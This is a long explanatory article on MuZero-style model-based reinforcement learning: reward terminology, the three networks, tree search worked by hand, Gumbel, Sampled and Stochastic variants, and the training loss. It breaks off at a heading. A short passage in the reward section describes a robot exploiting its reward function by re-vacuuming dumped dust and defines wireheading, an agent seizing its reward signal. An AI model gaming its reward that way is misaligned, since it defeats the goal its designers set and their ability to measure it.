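# MuZero-style reinforcement learning: what the learned world model represents and how it relates to reward

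## The parts of a planning agent and the different meanings of reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number it receives after each action. MuZero is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that the London laboratory DeepMind released as a preprint in 2019 and published in *Nature* in 2020. It plays board games and video games by planning, which means that before each move it tries out possible continuations inside a model of the game. It learns this model from play, without being given the rules. Its designers trained the model to predict only the reward, how well play is likely to go from a given situation, and the moves that the planning will favour. It is therefore unclear how much else about the game the model contains, and whether anyone could direct the planning at a goal other than the reward. Both questions are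 easy to muddle, partly because the literature uses "reward" for several different things.

### States, policies and values

A reinforcement-learning problem consists of an agent, which is the program that learns, and an environment, which is everything the program acts on. At each time step the environment is in some *state*, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The agent receives an *observation*, such as the image on a screen, which usually contains less information than the state. It then picks an *action*, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward.

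An observation can leave out part of the state. In chess, a picture of the board does not show how long the players have gone without a capture or a pawn move, and a player can claim a draw after fifty such moves by each side. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), who introduced MuZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, therefore gave the program the last 100 board positions in chess so that it could predict draws correctly. For Atari video games, they gave it the last 32 screen images and the actions taken, since an action may have no visible effect on the screen.

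A *policy* is a rule for acting: for every state it gives a probability to each available action. The *return* is what a policy tries to make large, namely the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. If *u* stands for the reward at each step, the return from time *t* is

$$G_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \gamma^2 u_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *discount* γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how quickly future rewards lose weight. MuZero used 0.997 in Atari, so a reward about 230 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. In board games it used a discount of 1, and the only reward came at the end of the game.

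The *value* of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there on if it follows a given policy. Values obey a relation known as the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,u_{t+1} + \gamma\, v_\pi(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s\,\right]$$

Here π is the policy and 𝔼 denotes an average over any randomness. The value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The equation is useful because it replaces a sum over all future rewards with the next reward and an estimate of the following state's value.

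For example, a robot vacuum cleaner is in a hallway with enough battery for one more cleaning job. It can clean the hallway rug for a reward of 4, which drains the battery. Or it can drive to the kitchen, for a reward of −1 because driving uses power, and clean up crumbs there for a reward of 10. The kitchen has a value of 10. With a discount of 0.9, the hallway has a value of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 under the policy "drive to the kitchen", 4 under the policy "clean the rug", and 6 under a policy of tossing a coin between the two.

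A value always belongs to a state and a policy together. An agent that compared only immediate rewards would clean the rug, because 4 is more than −1, and would get a lower return. The right choice also depends on the discount. At 0.4, the trip to the kitchen is worth only −1 + 0.4 × 10 = 3, so the agent should clean the rug.

### Learning with a model and without one

In reinforcement learning, a model is anything that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward received on the way there. *Model-free* methods have no such model and adjust their estimates of value, or the policy itself, directly from experience. A model-free robot vacuum would learn over many evenings that driving from the hallway to the kitchen is worth about 8, without representing what it would find there. A *model-based* one would predict the drive, the kitchen and the crumbs, and calculate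 the 8 from those predictions. If the owner starts keeping the kitchen door shut, the model-based robot can correct one prediction and recalculate, while the model-free robot has to lower its old estimate through repeated failures.

Before MuZero, planning programs dominated chess and Go, where programmers could supply a perfect simulator of the game, and model-free methods held the records in Atari. Learned models had done poorly in Atari, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute to how they were trained. Most were trained to reproduce the screen or the true state of the game. This uses much of a model's capacity on detail that may not matter to the choice of action, and small errors can compound as the planner looks further ahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues instead trained their model to predict only the quantities that planning uses.

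MuZero's direct predecessor was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. AlphaZero already combined a neural network with *tree search*, which means building a tree of imagined action sequences and concentrating on the promising ones. But it had the rules of the game, and Schrittwieser and colleagues list the three places where its search relied on them:

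- **Moving through the tree.** AlphaZero's simulator computed the exact board position that each imagined move would produce. MuZero has a learned *dynamics function* instead, a network that takes an internal state and an action and returns the next internal state and a predicted reward.
- **Legal moves.** AlphaZero removed illegal moves everywhere in the tree. MuZero removes them only at the root, the actual present position, where it can ask the environment which moves are legal. Deeper in the tree it relies on the network's having learned not to propose moves that never occurred in its training games.
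- **The end of the game.** AlphaZero stopped at a finished game and took the true result from the simulator. MuZero's search can run on past the end, and its designers trained the network to keep predicting the same value there.

The common description of MuZero as learning "without the rules" needs qualification, because the environment still provides the legal moves in the current position and the result of the game. MuZero lacks a simulator to plan with, so its search may include continuations that the rules forbid.

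MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2041% of a human tester's, compared with 1921% for R2D2, the best model-free program at the time. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games.

It is harder to say how much of this success is due to the model. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, the team replaced MuZero's training objective with a model-free one and removed the search. The resulting agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. This was only one game, and the objective and the search changed together, so the result does not isolate the model's contribution. In Atari generally, letting a trained MuZero search for longer helped only a little, with no further gain beyond about 100 imagined continuations per move, and the program played well even when it used its network's first guess without any search. Much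 of the search's benefit in Atari seems to have come during training, when it supplied better moves for the network to imitate. In Go, longer searches continued to improve play, up to about a hundred times the search time used in training.

MuZero's design is still relevant because David Silver, who co-wrote the MuZero paper, now leads Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised 1.1 billion dollars in April 2026. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that the company aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that has invested in the company, describes the aim as agents that discover new knowledge for themselves instead of depending on human-generated data. Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning at Ineffable Intelligence,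 was the first author of the 2017 paper on the value prediction network, which Schrittwieser and colleagues call perhaps the closest precursor to MuZero.

### Five things close to the word "reward"

Suppose the vacuum cleaner's charging dock contains a small program that awards points for dust collected and sends the score to the robot by radio. Suppose also that the owner has guests coming at six and cares how clean the floor is.

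| Term | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | The number the agent receives from outside after each action | The 10 that arrives from the dock once the kitchen is done |
| Reward function | The rule or code, outside the agent, that produces the reward signal | The dock's program: one point per gram of dust, minus one point for each drive between rooms |
| Predicted reward | The agent's own estimate, made by its model, of the reward an imagined action would bring | The 9.6 that the robot's model gives for cleaning the kitchen, while the robot is still in the hallway |
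| Value | The predicted discounted sum of future rewards from a state onward | The hallway's −1 + 0.9 × 9.6, or about 7.6 |
| Specified utility | A function written by the designers that scores predicted outcomes, in place of a learned reward estimate | The owner's formula: the share of the floor that will be clean at six |

Textbooks define value both as the true expected return, which was 8 in the earlier calculation, and as the agent's estimate of it. The table uses the estimate because that is the number available to a planning program.

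Each of these can be wrong while the others are correct. If the cat has eaten the crumbs, the robot predicted a reward of 9.6 but the reward signal is 0. This is a prediction error, and more training will reduce it. If the robot empties its dustbin onto the floor and vacuums up the same dust, the dock rewards it a second time. The reward function has run as written, and the robot's predictions may have been perfect, but the floor is no cleaner. The fault is in the reward function, and no amount of training on the reward signal would fix it. If the owner reprograms the dock to reward quietness instead, the reward signal changes with the next action, but the robot's predicted rewards and values still reflect the old reward for dust until it has trained on the new signal.

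Published descriptions draw these boundaries differently. Willamette University's teaching notes, *Components of Reinforcement Learning*, list the reward function as a component of the agent. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* places the computation of reward in the environment because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. This placement is more useful here because it separates the reward rule from the agent's beliefs about it. However, it is a convention and does not prevent a machine that can reach its own dock from tampering with its reward. Researchers use the word *wireheading* for an agent seeking control of the reward signal itself instead of what the signal was meant to measure.

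The MuZero paper writes *u* for the reward that the environment delivers and *r* for the model's estimate. Its wording is looser than its notation, because it describes the dynamics function as producing "an immediate reward" when the function produces a predicted reward. The difference matters because MuZero's search uses only the model's estimates. To score an imagined line of play, the search adds up the predicted rewards along the way and adds a discounted value estimate at the end. The reward signal shapes those estimates during training, but the search doesn't use that signal or run the reward function.

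MuZero as published does not include a specified utility. People write both specified utilities and reward functions, but the dock's program scores what has happened, outside the robot and after it acts, while the owner's formula would be used during planning to score what the robot predicts before it acts. A designer could write a better reward function instead, though Sutton and Barto leave some doubt about whether that would be enough. They say that a single number may not be an adequate notion of a goal, although it is "surprisingly flexible". A planner that used the owner's formula directly would also not need to learn from thousands of scored evenings what the owner could have written in one line.

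The formula needs an input whose meaning is known. In AlphaZero's search, every point in the tree is a board position, so a designer who wanted the program to value its bishops could write a function that counts them in any imagined position. The network's value estimates would still reflect winning, though, and would need retraining. In MuZero's search, each point in the tree is a *latent state*, a vector of numbers that represents a situation inside the agent. The designers gave those numbers no meaning beyond their use for prediction. Training a robot vacuum cleaner this way would encourage its latent states to represent dust, which earns points, but not a scratch on the parquet, which earns nothing even if the owner minds it.

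Designers who want an agent to pursue something they have written down would have to connect it to what the agent's model predicts. For the owner's formula, the latent state would have to include information about the condition of the floor. Someone would then have to build a *readout*, a function that extracts the clean share of the floor from the vector. The readout would also have to stay accurate in the imagined evenings that the planner selects. This is hard because a planner that searches for high scores will also find evenings that the readout wrongly scores high.

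## Setting up the three networks and the search

To attach a readout or a specified utility to MuZero, a designer has to know which part of the program produces each number that the planning uses. The model consists of three functions, all neural networks, which the designers train together:

| Function | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Representation function *h* | The observations up to the present | The latent state of the present situation |
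| Dynamics function *g* | A latent state and one action | The next latent state and a predicted reward |
| Prediction function *f* | A latent state | A policy prior and a value |

In symbols, where *k* counts imagined steps from the present, *o* stands for an observation and *a* for an action:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The representation function runs once per search. In Atari, it takes the last 32 screen images and actions, about 1.2 million numbers, and returns a 6 by 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell, or 9,216 in total. After that, the search gets no new observations and works only with latent states, so it can't recover any information about the screen that the representation function left out.

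The dynamics function simulates a single step of play. It is deterministic, so the same latent state and action always give the same result. Applying it repeatedly is called *unrolling* and produces a sequence of simulated steps.

The prediction function *f* evaluates a latent state. Its *policy prior* gives each action a probability, as a first guess at which actions are good. Reward comes from *g* because it belongs to a step, while value comes from *f* because it belongs to a state. In Atari, the networks output reward and value as probabilities over 601 whole numbers on a compressed scale, and the program converts them back to ordinary numbers before the search uses them. In chess, shogi and Go, where the only reward comes at the end, Schrittwieser and colleagues did not train the reward output, so the information about winning is in the values.

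Many other world models have more parts than MuZero. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Il-Seok Oh, 2026) describes a general template with an encoder, a memory of past steps, a dynamics model that samples possible next states, and a decoder that turns latent states back into observations. MuZero has no decoder, so a designer cannot directly use the model to display the position the search is considering.

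### One search, stage by stage

The search builds a tree whose root is the latent state of the current situation and whose other nodes are predicted latent states. For every action at every node, the program stores a visit count *N*, a mean estimated return *Q*, the prior *P*, the predicted reward and the next latent state. It runs a fixed number of *simulations*, each of which adds at most one node to the tree.

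A simulation begins with selection. Starting at the root, the program repeatedly takes the action with the highest score until it reaches an action that it has not tried before. The score comes from a formula called pUCT, in which *n* is the total number of visits to all the actions at the node:

$$Q(s,a) + c(n)\,\frac{\sqrt{n}\;P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)} \qquad\text{with}\qquad c(n) = 1.25 + \log\frac{n + 19653}{19652}$$

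The first term is the action's estimated return so far. The second is a bonus that is larger for actions with a high prior probability and few visits. The bonus shrinks as the action is visited and grows slowly as other actions are visited, so the search eventually tries even rarely visited actions.

The factor *c*(*n*) sets the overall weight of the bonus. The weight starts at 1.25 and reaches only about 1.29 after 800 visits, because the constant 19652 is so large. It would take about 49,000 visits to double, so an implementer can treat it as fixed at 1.25 for the budgets that MuZero used.

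In the next step, expansion, the dynamics function predicts the reward and latent state for the untried action, and the prediction function computes the new node's prior and value. The program stores these results, and later simulations that follow the same path look them up, so each simulation calls each of the two networks at most once.

The last stage is backup, in which the program updates the estimates along the path it took. If the path ends at step *l*, the return for the action taken at step *k* is

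$$r^k + \gamma r^{k+1} + \dots + \gamma^{\,l-k} r^l + \gamma^{\,l-k+1} v^l$$

This is the discounted sum of the predicted rewards from that action onward, plus the discounted value of the new node. The program averages it into the action's *Q* and adds one to the action's visit count.

Anyone implementing the search from the MuZero preprint should check this step, because the preprint's formulas, taken literally, update an action's estimate with the return from the next state onward and leave out the reward for the action itself. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) gives the one-step backup as *r* + γ*V*′, which includes that reward. The calculation below uses this version.

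There is one more complication. The pUCT formula adds an estimated return to a bonus based on probabilities, which works only if the two are on similar scales. Atari scores can run into the hundreds of thousands, and the bonus would then have no effect. MuZero therefore rescales the estimates to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found in the tree so far:

$$\overline{Q}(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a) - \min Q}{\max Q - \min Q}$$

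A designer could instead divide by the highest possible score, but would need to know that score for every game. With MuZero's method, multiplying every predicted reward and value by the same positive number does not change the search. An implementation needs a special case for the start of the search, when the lowest and highest values are equal and the formula would divide by zero.

### A search worked by hand

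Suppose an agent can go left or right. The prior gives left 0.6 and right 0.4. The model predicts a reward of 0 for going left, into a state with a value of 0.5, and a reward of 0.5 for going right, into a state with a value of 0.2. The discount is 0.9. The returns are then

- left: 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45
- right: 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.68

Right is the better action according to the model, but the search starts with only the priors, and each untried action has an estimate of 0. To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves out normalisation and holds each action's mean at the return from its first visit.

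| Simulation | Visits so far (left, right) | Score of left | Score of right | Action tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | Left |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0.825 | 0.500 | Left |
| 3 | 2, 0 | 0.804 | 0.707 | Left |
| 4 | 3, 0 | 0.775 | 0.866 | Right |
| 5 | 3, 1 | 0.825 | 1.180 | Right |
| 6 | 3, 2 | 0.869 | 1.053 | Right |
| 7 | 3, 3 | 0.909 | 0.986 | Right |

In the first simulation, the scores tie because the bonus is zero when there are no visits, so the search chooses left, which has the higher prior. In the second, left scores 0.45 + 0.6 × ½ × 1.25 = 0.825, and right scores 0 + 0.4 × 1 × 1.25 = 0.5. Left also scores higher in the third, but by the fourth, the bonus for the untried action has grown enough that the search chooses right. That simulation gives right a value of 0.68, and the next three simulations choose right too.

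In a real search, the means would change as visits accumulated. The second visit to left would continue to a further action and add a node there. If that step had a predicted reward of 0.1 and led to a state with a value of 0.6, the return would be 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.6 = 0.576, and the mean for left would rise from 0.45 to 0.513. Once the tree held the two estimates 0.45 and 0.68, normalisation would rescale them to 0 and 1, making the gap more than four times as large and directing more of the search to the right.

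When the simulations run out, the agent chooses an action from the visit counts, not from the estimates. The probability of each action is

$$p(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/T}}$$

where *T*, the *temperature*, controls how strongly the choice favours the most visited action. After seven simulations, left has three visits and right has four. At a temperature of 1, the agent goes right 57% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 64% of the time, and at 0.25, 76%. In Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues used these three temperatures one after the other, with 1 for the first half of training and a quarter of training for each of the others. The agent therefore explores widely at first and later settles on what the search prefers. The visit counts, together with the search's estimate of the root's value, also serve as training targets for the networks.

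### What the search does not look at

Every number in the example came from a network. The prediction function produced the priors 0.6 and 0.4 and the values 0.5 and 0.2, and the dynamics function produced the rewards 0 and 0.5. The program never ran the environment's reward function or received a reward signal. If the environment actually gave no reward for going right, the search would still estimate 0.68, and it would repeat that estimate in the same situation until training on the reward signal had lowered the prediction.

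A designer can therefore change what the search optimises for by altering the numbers it receives, without changing the reward function. Replacing only the predicted rewards would not be enough, because the leaf values also summarise the rewards of past play. In the example, the leaf values supply the whole estimate for left and 0.18 of the 0.68 for right.

The search also runs without most of the game's rules. MuZero removes illegal moves only at the root. Many moves in its chess move list are illegal in any given position, and deeper in the tree the search relies on the prior to give them very low probabilities. For example, an illegal move with a prior of 0.001 and an estimate of 0 scores only about 0.04 after 800 visits to its parent node, on a scale where the best estimate is 1, so the search will almost never try it. But if the prior is wrong, nothing else stops the search from following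 an impossible line.

The search doesn't treat the end of a game specially either. If going right ended the game, the search could still add nodes after that move, and it would use the network's values for them. Even a win in the tree is therefore only the network's estimate.

### How many simulations to run

The number of simulations largely determines how much computation a search needs. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) describes it as the usual measure of a tree search's computing budget, because running the network at each expansion is often the bottleneck. MuZero used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, where there are fewer actions to choose from. For each board game, the team used 1,000 of Google's specialised AI chips for self-play and 16 for training. Each Atari game needed only 32 for self-play and 8 for training, partly because the searches were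 shorter.

More simulations help most in games that need exact calculation. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero could learn an effective policy in Ms. Pac-Man with only 6 simulations per move, fewer than the game's 8 possible actions, although agents with more simulations did much better.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined where the benefit comes from. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a 9×9 board. They scored each version on a scale from 0 for a random policy to 100 for the full algorithm:

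| Use of the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (the model looks one step ahead to make training targets) | 46.7 |
| Making training targets | 68.5 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100 |

Most of the gain came from searching during training. A designer with limited computing power could therefore drop the search after training and act on the policy prior, with a modest loss of performance in most of these tasks. However, search after training mattered a good deal in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum.

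Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to two steps and still got reasonable performance in Sokoban and Go. Using more simulations generally improved training, but using too many made the results worse in many of the tasks. In the seven tasks other than Go, they also gave the trained agents up to 625 simulations. The median score at 625 was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the original budgets of 10 to 50. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that errors in the model may accumulate over longer imagined sequences. The policy prior gives some protection by keeping the search near situations where the networks are accurate.

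These results are a reason to start with a small search budget and raise it only if performance improves. Another reason for caution applies to an agent with a specified utility, since a longer search is more likely to find plans that the model wrongly scores high.

### Gumbel MuZero for small budgets

Running very few simulations can make the policy worse, as the left-and-right example shows. If the search stops after four simulations, left has three visits and right has one, so at a temperature of 1 the agent goes left 75% of the time. By the model's own estimates, this policy is worth 0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.68 = 0.51, while the prior alone was worth 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.68 = 0.54. The search has found the better action but still made the policy worse, because the visit counts mostly reflect the order in which the program tried the actions. Training the network to imitate those counts would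 shift its policy further toward left, the worse action.

Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, redesigned the search to avoid this. They also show why trying the most probable actions and taking the best of them is not enough. Suppose three actions have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 0, 0 and 1. Sampling from the prior earns 0.2 on average. A search that uses its two simulations on the two most probable actions never tries the third, so it earns 0.

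Their solution, Gumbel MuZero, starts by choosing at random which actions to try. The program takes the logarithm of each action's prior and adds a random number drawn from a distribution named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel. It keeps the actions with the highest totals. Adding Gumbel noise in this way is equivalent to drawing actions from the prior without drawing the same one twice. After evaluating the chosen actions, the program picks the one with the highest

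$$g(a) + \text{logits}(a) + \sigma(q(a))$$

where *g(a)* is the same random number as before (not the dynamics function), logits(*a*) is the logarithm of the prior, *q(a)* is the estimated return, and σ is any function that increases with *q*.

Without the last term, the winner would be a sample from the prior, and so exactly as good as the prior on average. Adding a term that increases with *q* can change the winner only to an action with an equal or higher *q*. The result is therefore at least as good as the prior on average, even with two simulations. The argument depends on using the same random numbers both times.

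If there are enough simulations to visit each action more than once, Gumbel MuZero uses Sequential Halving at the root. With 200 simulations and 16 actions, for example, it runs four rounds of 50 simulations and drops the worse half of the actions after each round. The 16 actions get about 3 visits each in the first round, the remaining 8 get about 6 each, the next 4 get about 12, and the final 2 get 25. The agent plays the last remaining action instead of sampling from visit counts.

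Gumbel MuZero also replaces visit counts as the training target for the policy. It adds σ(*q*) to the logarithm of each action's prior and converts the totals back into probabilities. For actions the search did not try, it uses an estimate of the state's overall value in place of *q*, so the search counts neither for nor against them. In the left-and-right example, two simulations would be enough to try each action once. With the constants Danihelka and colleagues used for Go, the new target would assign more than 99.99% of the probability to right, compared with 25% from the four-simulation search above.

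The experiments support the theory. On a 9×9 Go board, ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with 2. In Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero failed with 4 or fewer, and Gumbel MuZero again learned with 2. With 400 simulations on the full 19×19 board, Gumbel MuZero matched or exceeded MuZero. Hamrick and colleagues had also replaced the visit-count target in the experiments where they found that 2 simulations could be enough in Ms. Pac-Man, which suggests that the target caused much of the problem.

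The guarantee requires reliable value estimates and correct backups, according to *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026). Gumbel MuZero improves the policy as measured by the learned model's estimates, so if those are wrong, the policy's real performance may get worse. Danihelka and colleagues saw a related effect in the Atari game Beam Rider, where the screen does not show everything that matters. Performance fell when they gave the estimated returns too much weight compared with the prior.

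Gumbel MuZero is probably the best default for a new project with modest computing resources. Experiments with it take less computation, and its developers have released the code as an open-source library, mctx.

### Sampled MuZero for large or continuous action sets

Ordinary MuZero lists every possible action at each node. This is impossible for a robot arm whose joints can take any angle, and it takes a lot of computation when there are thousands of options. Hubert and colleagues developed Sampled MuZero, which draws a small number of actions, *K*, at each node and searches only among those. It normally draws them from the policy prior, so more probable actions are more likely to be included.

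The prior then needs an adjustment. Suppose the program draws 20 joint angles from the prior. More of them will come from the regions that the prior favours. If the pUCT formula also multiplied each angle's bonus by its prior probability, it would count the prior twice. Hubert and colleagues therefore replace the prior *π* in the formula with

$$\hat\pi_\beta(s,a) \propto \frac{\hat\beta(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)}\,\pi(s,a)$$

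Here β is the distribution the program draws from, and β̂ is the share of the draws each action received. If the program draws from the prior, β and *π* cancel and only β̂ remains. Each of the 20 angles then gets a prior of 1/20. The rest of the algorithm stays the same, and as *K* grows, the result approaches that of a search over all actions. In tests, the adjusted formula was much more robust than the original.

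Sampled MuZero needs surprisingly few action samples. In Go, which has 362 possible actions, sampling 50 at each node brought performance close to that of searching over all of them. In Ms. Pac-Man, which has 18 actions, 2 samples were too few, but 3 worked nearly as well as using every action. Both comparisons used only one training run per setting. Some high-dimensional tasks needed only 5 samples. Sampled MuZero also learned to control a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions from screen images alone.

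The results were weaker under difficult conditions. Hubert and colleagues tested the method on a benchmark that adds complications such as delays and random disturbances to simulated robots. They report that it significantly outperformed the alternatives at all three difficulty levels. But in their table for the hardest level, it was slightly behind the best competitor on a four-legged robot and last of four methods on the humanoid, where every method scored close to zero.

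Sampling makes sense when listing the actions is impossible or too slow. With a few dozen actions there is little reason to use it, since the search can choose only from the actions the program drew. Sampling can also be combined with Gumbel MuZero. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* draws candidate actions from a bell-shaped distribution and then runs a Gumbel search over them.

### Stochastic MuZero for chance events

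MuZero's dynamics function returns a single next state, which can mislead the search when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner can clean the kitchen for a guaranteed return of 8, or drive to the living room, where a cat is asleep half the time. The robot can clean the living room for a return of 10 if the cat is asleep, but leaves and gets nothing if the cat is awake. Driving to the living room is worth 5 on average, so the kitchen is the better choice.

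In the training data, however, the robot cleaned the living room only when the cat was asleep. A deterministic model trained on this data learns that "drive to the living room, then clean" brings 10. The search favours that sequence over the kitchen because it treats cleaning as something the robot can simply decide to do. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses this error. The model's value after the first action is correct (5 in the example), but its value after the second is biased because the hidden outcome influenced both the action and the return in the data. A correct calculation chooses the best action for each outcome, then averages the resulting values over the outcomes.

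The same paper reports that MuZero nevertheless did surprisingly well in environments with chance events. One reason is that the prior makes the search less likely to enter a misleading branch if the action leading there is not the most probable one. This protection depends on the details of the task, so relying on it is risky.

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2022) introduced Stochastic MuZero, which divides each imagined step in two. The agent's action first leads to an *afterstate*, the situation after the action but before any random event. The model then predicts the probability of each of a limited set of chance outcomes, and the selected outcome leads to the next latent state. In the puzzle game 2048, for instance, sliding the tiles gives the afterstate, and then a new tile appears at random. The search tree alternates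 between nodes where the agent chooses an action and nodes where the search draws an outcome according to its predicted probability.

Chance nodes add branches to the tree, so the same number of simulations searches less deeply. In a deterministic environment, chance nodes bring no benefit. Where chance matters, a designer can partly offset the lost depth by using the Gumbel method at the root. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) combined this method with Stochastic MuZero's handling of chance deeper in the tree, and the resulting agent learned well with only 2 simulations per move.

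## Training the networks from rewards and search results

MuZero's search relies on its networks' predictions, which MuZero improves by training on its own play. It saves each game along with the search results, then trains the networks to predict the rewards and those results. Better networks improve the search, which then produces better training data.

### From a game to a training example

Programs called *actors* play games while another program, the *learner*, trains the networks. The actors switch to the newest networks every 1,000 training steps. At each move, an actor runs a search and uses the visit counts to pick an action. It adds random noise to the prior at the root so that the search occasionally tries actions with low prior probability. It then stores the observation, the action, the reward signal, the visit counts and the search's estimate of the position's value.

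These records go into a *replay buffer*. For each board game, Schrittwieser and colleagues kept the latest one million games. An Atari game can last half an hour, so the actors sent in stretches of 200 moves, and the buffer held the latest 125,000 stretches.

The learner draws positions from the buffer, 2,048 at a time in board games and 1,024 in Atari, and repeats this a million times. In board games every position is equally likely to be drawn. In Atari, the probability is proportional to the gap between the search's value estimate and the return computed afterwards. A position with four times the gap is drawn four times as often, but is given a quarter of the weight each time, so the uneven sampling does not bias the result.

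For each position, the learner gives the representation function the observations up to that moment. It then unrolls the dynamics function for five steps, using the next five actions the agent took. The networks don't get the later observations. At the third step, for example, they must predict the reward and the search results from the original observations and three actions, although the search that produced those results used the newer observations.

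### The loss, term by term

The *loss* is a single number that measures how wrong the predictions are, and training adjusts the networks to reduce it. For a position at time *t*, it is

$$\ell_t = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \sum_{k=0}^{5} \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \sum_{k=0}^{5} \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}^k) + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The last term penalises large network weights θ. The other terms compare predictions with targets from the stored game:

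| Prediction | Target | Comparisons per position |
|---|---|---|
| Reward *r* | The reward signal *u* that the agent received at that step | 5 |
| Policy prior **p** | The share of visits π that each action got in the search at that step | 6 |
| Value *v* | A return *z*, made up of the next few reward signals and the value from a later search | 6 |

The MuZero preprint starts all three sums at *k* = 0, but no action precedes the root, so there is no predicted reward to compare. The version above starts the reward sum at *k* = 1, as do *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) and *ReZero* (2024).

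**Reward.** This is the only target that comes entirely from the environment. In Atari, the program first compresses the reward with the function

$$h(x) = \text{sign}(x)\left(\sqrt{|x|+1} - 1\right) + 0.001x$$

and then splits it between the two nearest whole numbers. A reward of 10 becomes about 2.33, so the target puts 67% on 2 and 33% on 3. The loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the network's probabilities, a measure that is lowest when the two match.

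**Policy.** In the left-and-right search, the prior was 60% left and 40% right, and after seven simulations the visits were three and four. The target is therefore 43% left and 57% right. The cross-entropy is

$$-(0.43 \ln 0.6 + 0.57 \ln 0.4) \approx 0.74$$

and training lowers it by shifting the prior toward right. It cannot fall below 0.68, its level when the prior equals the target, so a policy loss that levels off above zero is not a fault.

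The preprint omits the minus sign from its cross-entropy formulas, so minimising them as printed would train the network away from the target. MuZero uses the full distribution as the target at every step, but the simplified sample code in Ghoshana Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the root's target to its most visited action, which would turn 43% and 57% into 0% and 100%.

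**Value.** The target adds up the next *n* reward signals and completes the sum with the value ν that a search estimated *n* steps later:

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

Suppose the agent received rewards of 0 and 1 after a position, the search two steps later estimated a value of 2.0, and the discount is 0.9. The value target is then 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2.0 = 2.52, of which 0.9 comes from the rewards received and 1.62 from the search's estimate.

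The estimate matters even more in Atari, where *n* is 10 and the discount is 0.997, so the search value enters the target with a weight of 0.97. The values learned in Atari therefore depend heavily on the agent's earlier value estimates. Board games need no estimate because the target is the final result, which is −1, 0 or 1.

The search value is an average over all the simulations, including the exploratory ones. In the left-and-right example it is 3/7 × 0.45 + 4/7 × 0.68 = 0.58, which is lower than the better action's 0.68. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) trained MuZero with TD(λ), which blends returns of several lengths instead of using a fixed *n*.

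### Backpropagation through the whole chain

After computing the loss, the learner uses *backpropagation* to work out how each network weight contributed to the error. The representation function and the five dynamics steps form one calculation, so an error in the fifth predicted reward can change the weights in every part of it. These changes put information about the game into the latent state. For example, if the fifth reward depended on where a ghost stood on the original screen, the representation function has to encode the ghost's position, and the dynamics function has to preserve that information for five steps, to predict the reward.

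Schrittwieser and colleagues divide the loss at each step by the number of steps and halve the signal each time it passes back through the dynamics function. The halving alone reduces an error signal from the fifth step to a sixteenth of its strength by the time it reaches the first application of that function. Without this scaling, the dynamics function would receive larger corrections the further the learner unrolled it. The researchers also rescale every latent state to lie between 0 and 1, to keep its values from growing.

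Unrolling the model for several steps during training helps even if the agent never plans that far ahead. In 2021, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained versions of the model on recorded Atari games and had each version choose the action with the highest predicted value, looking at most one step ahead. The median score was 105% with a model trained on one step and 159% with a model trained on five. The researchers suggest that training the network to predict further ahead helps it learn a better internal representation.

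### The latent state has no target

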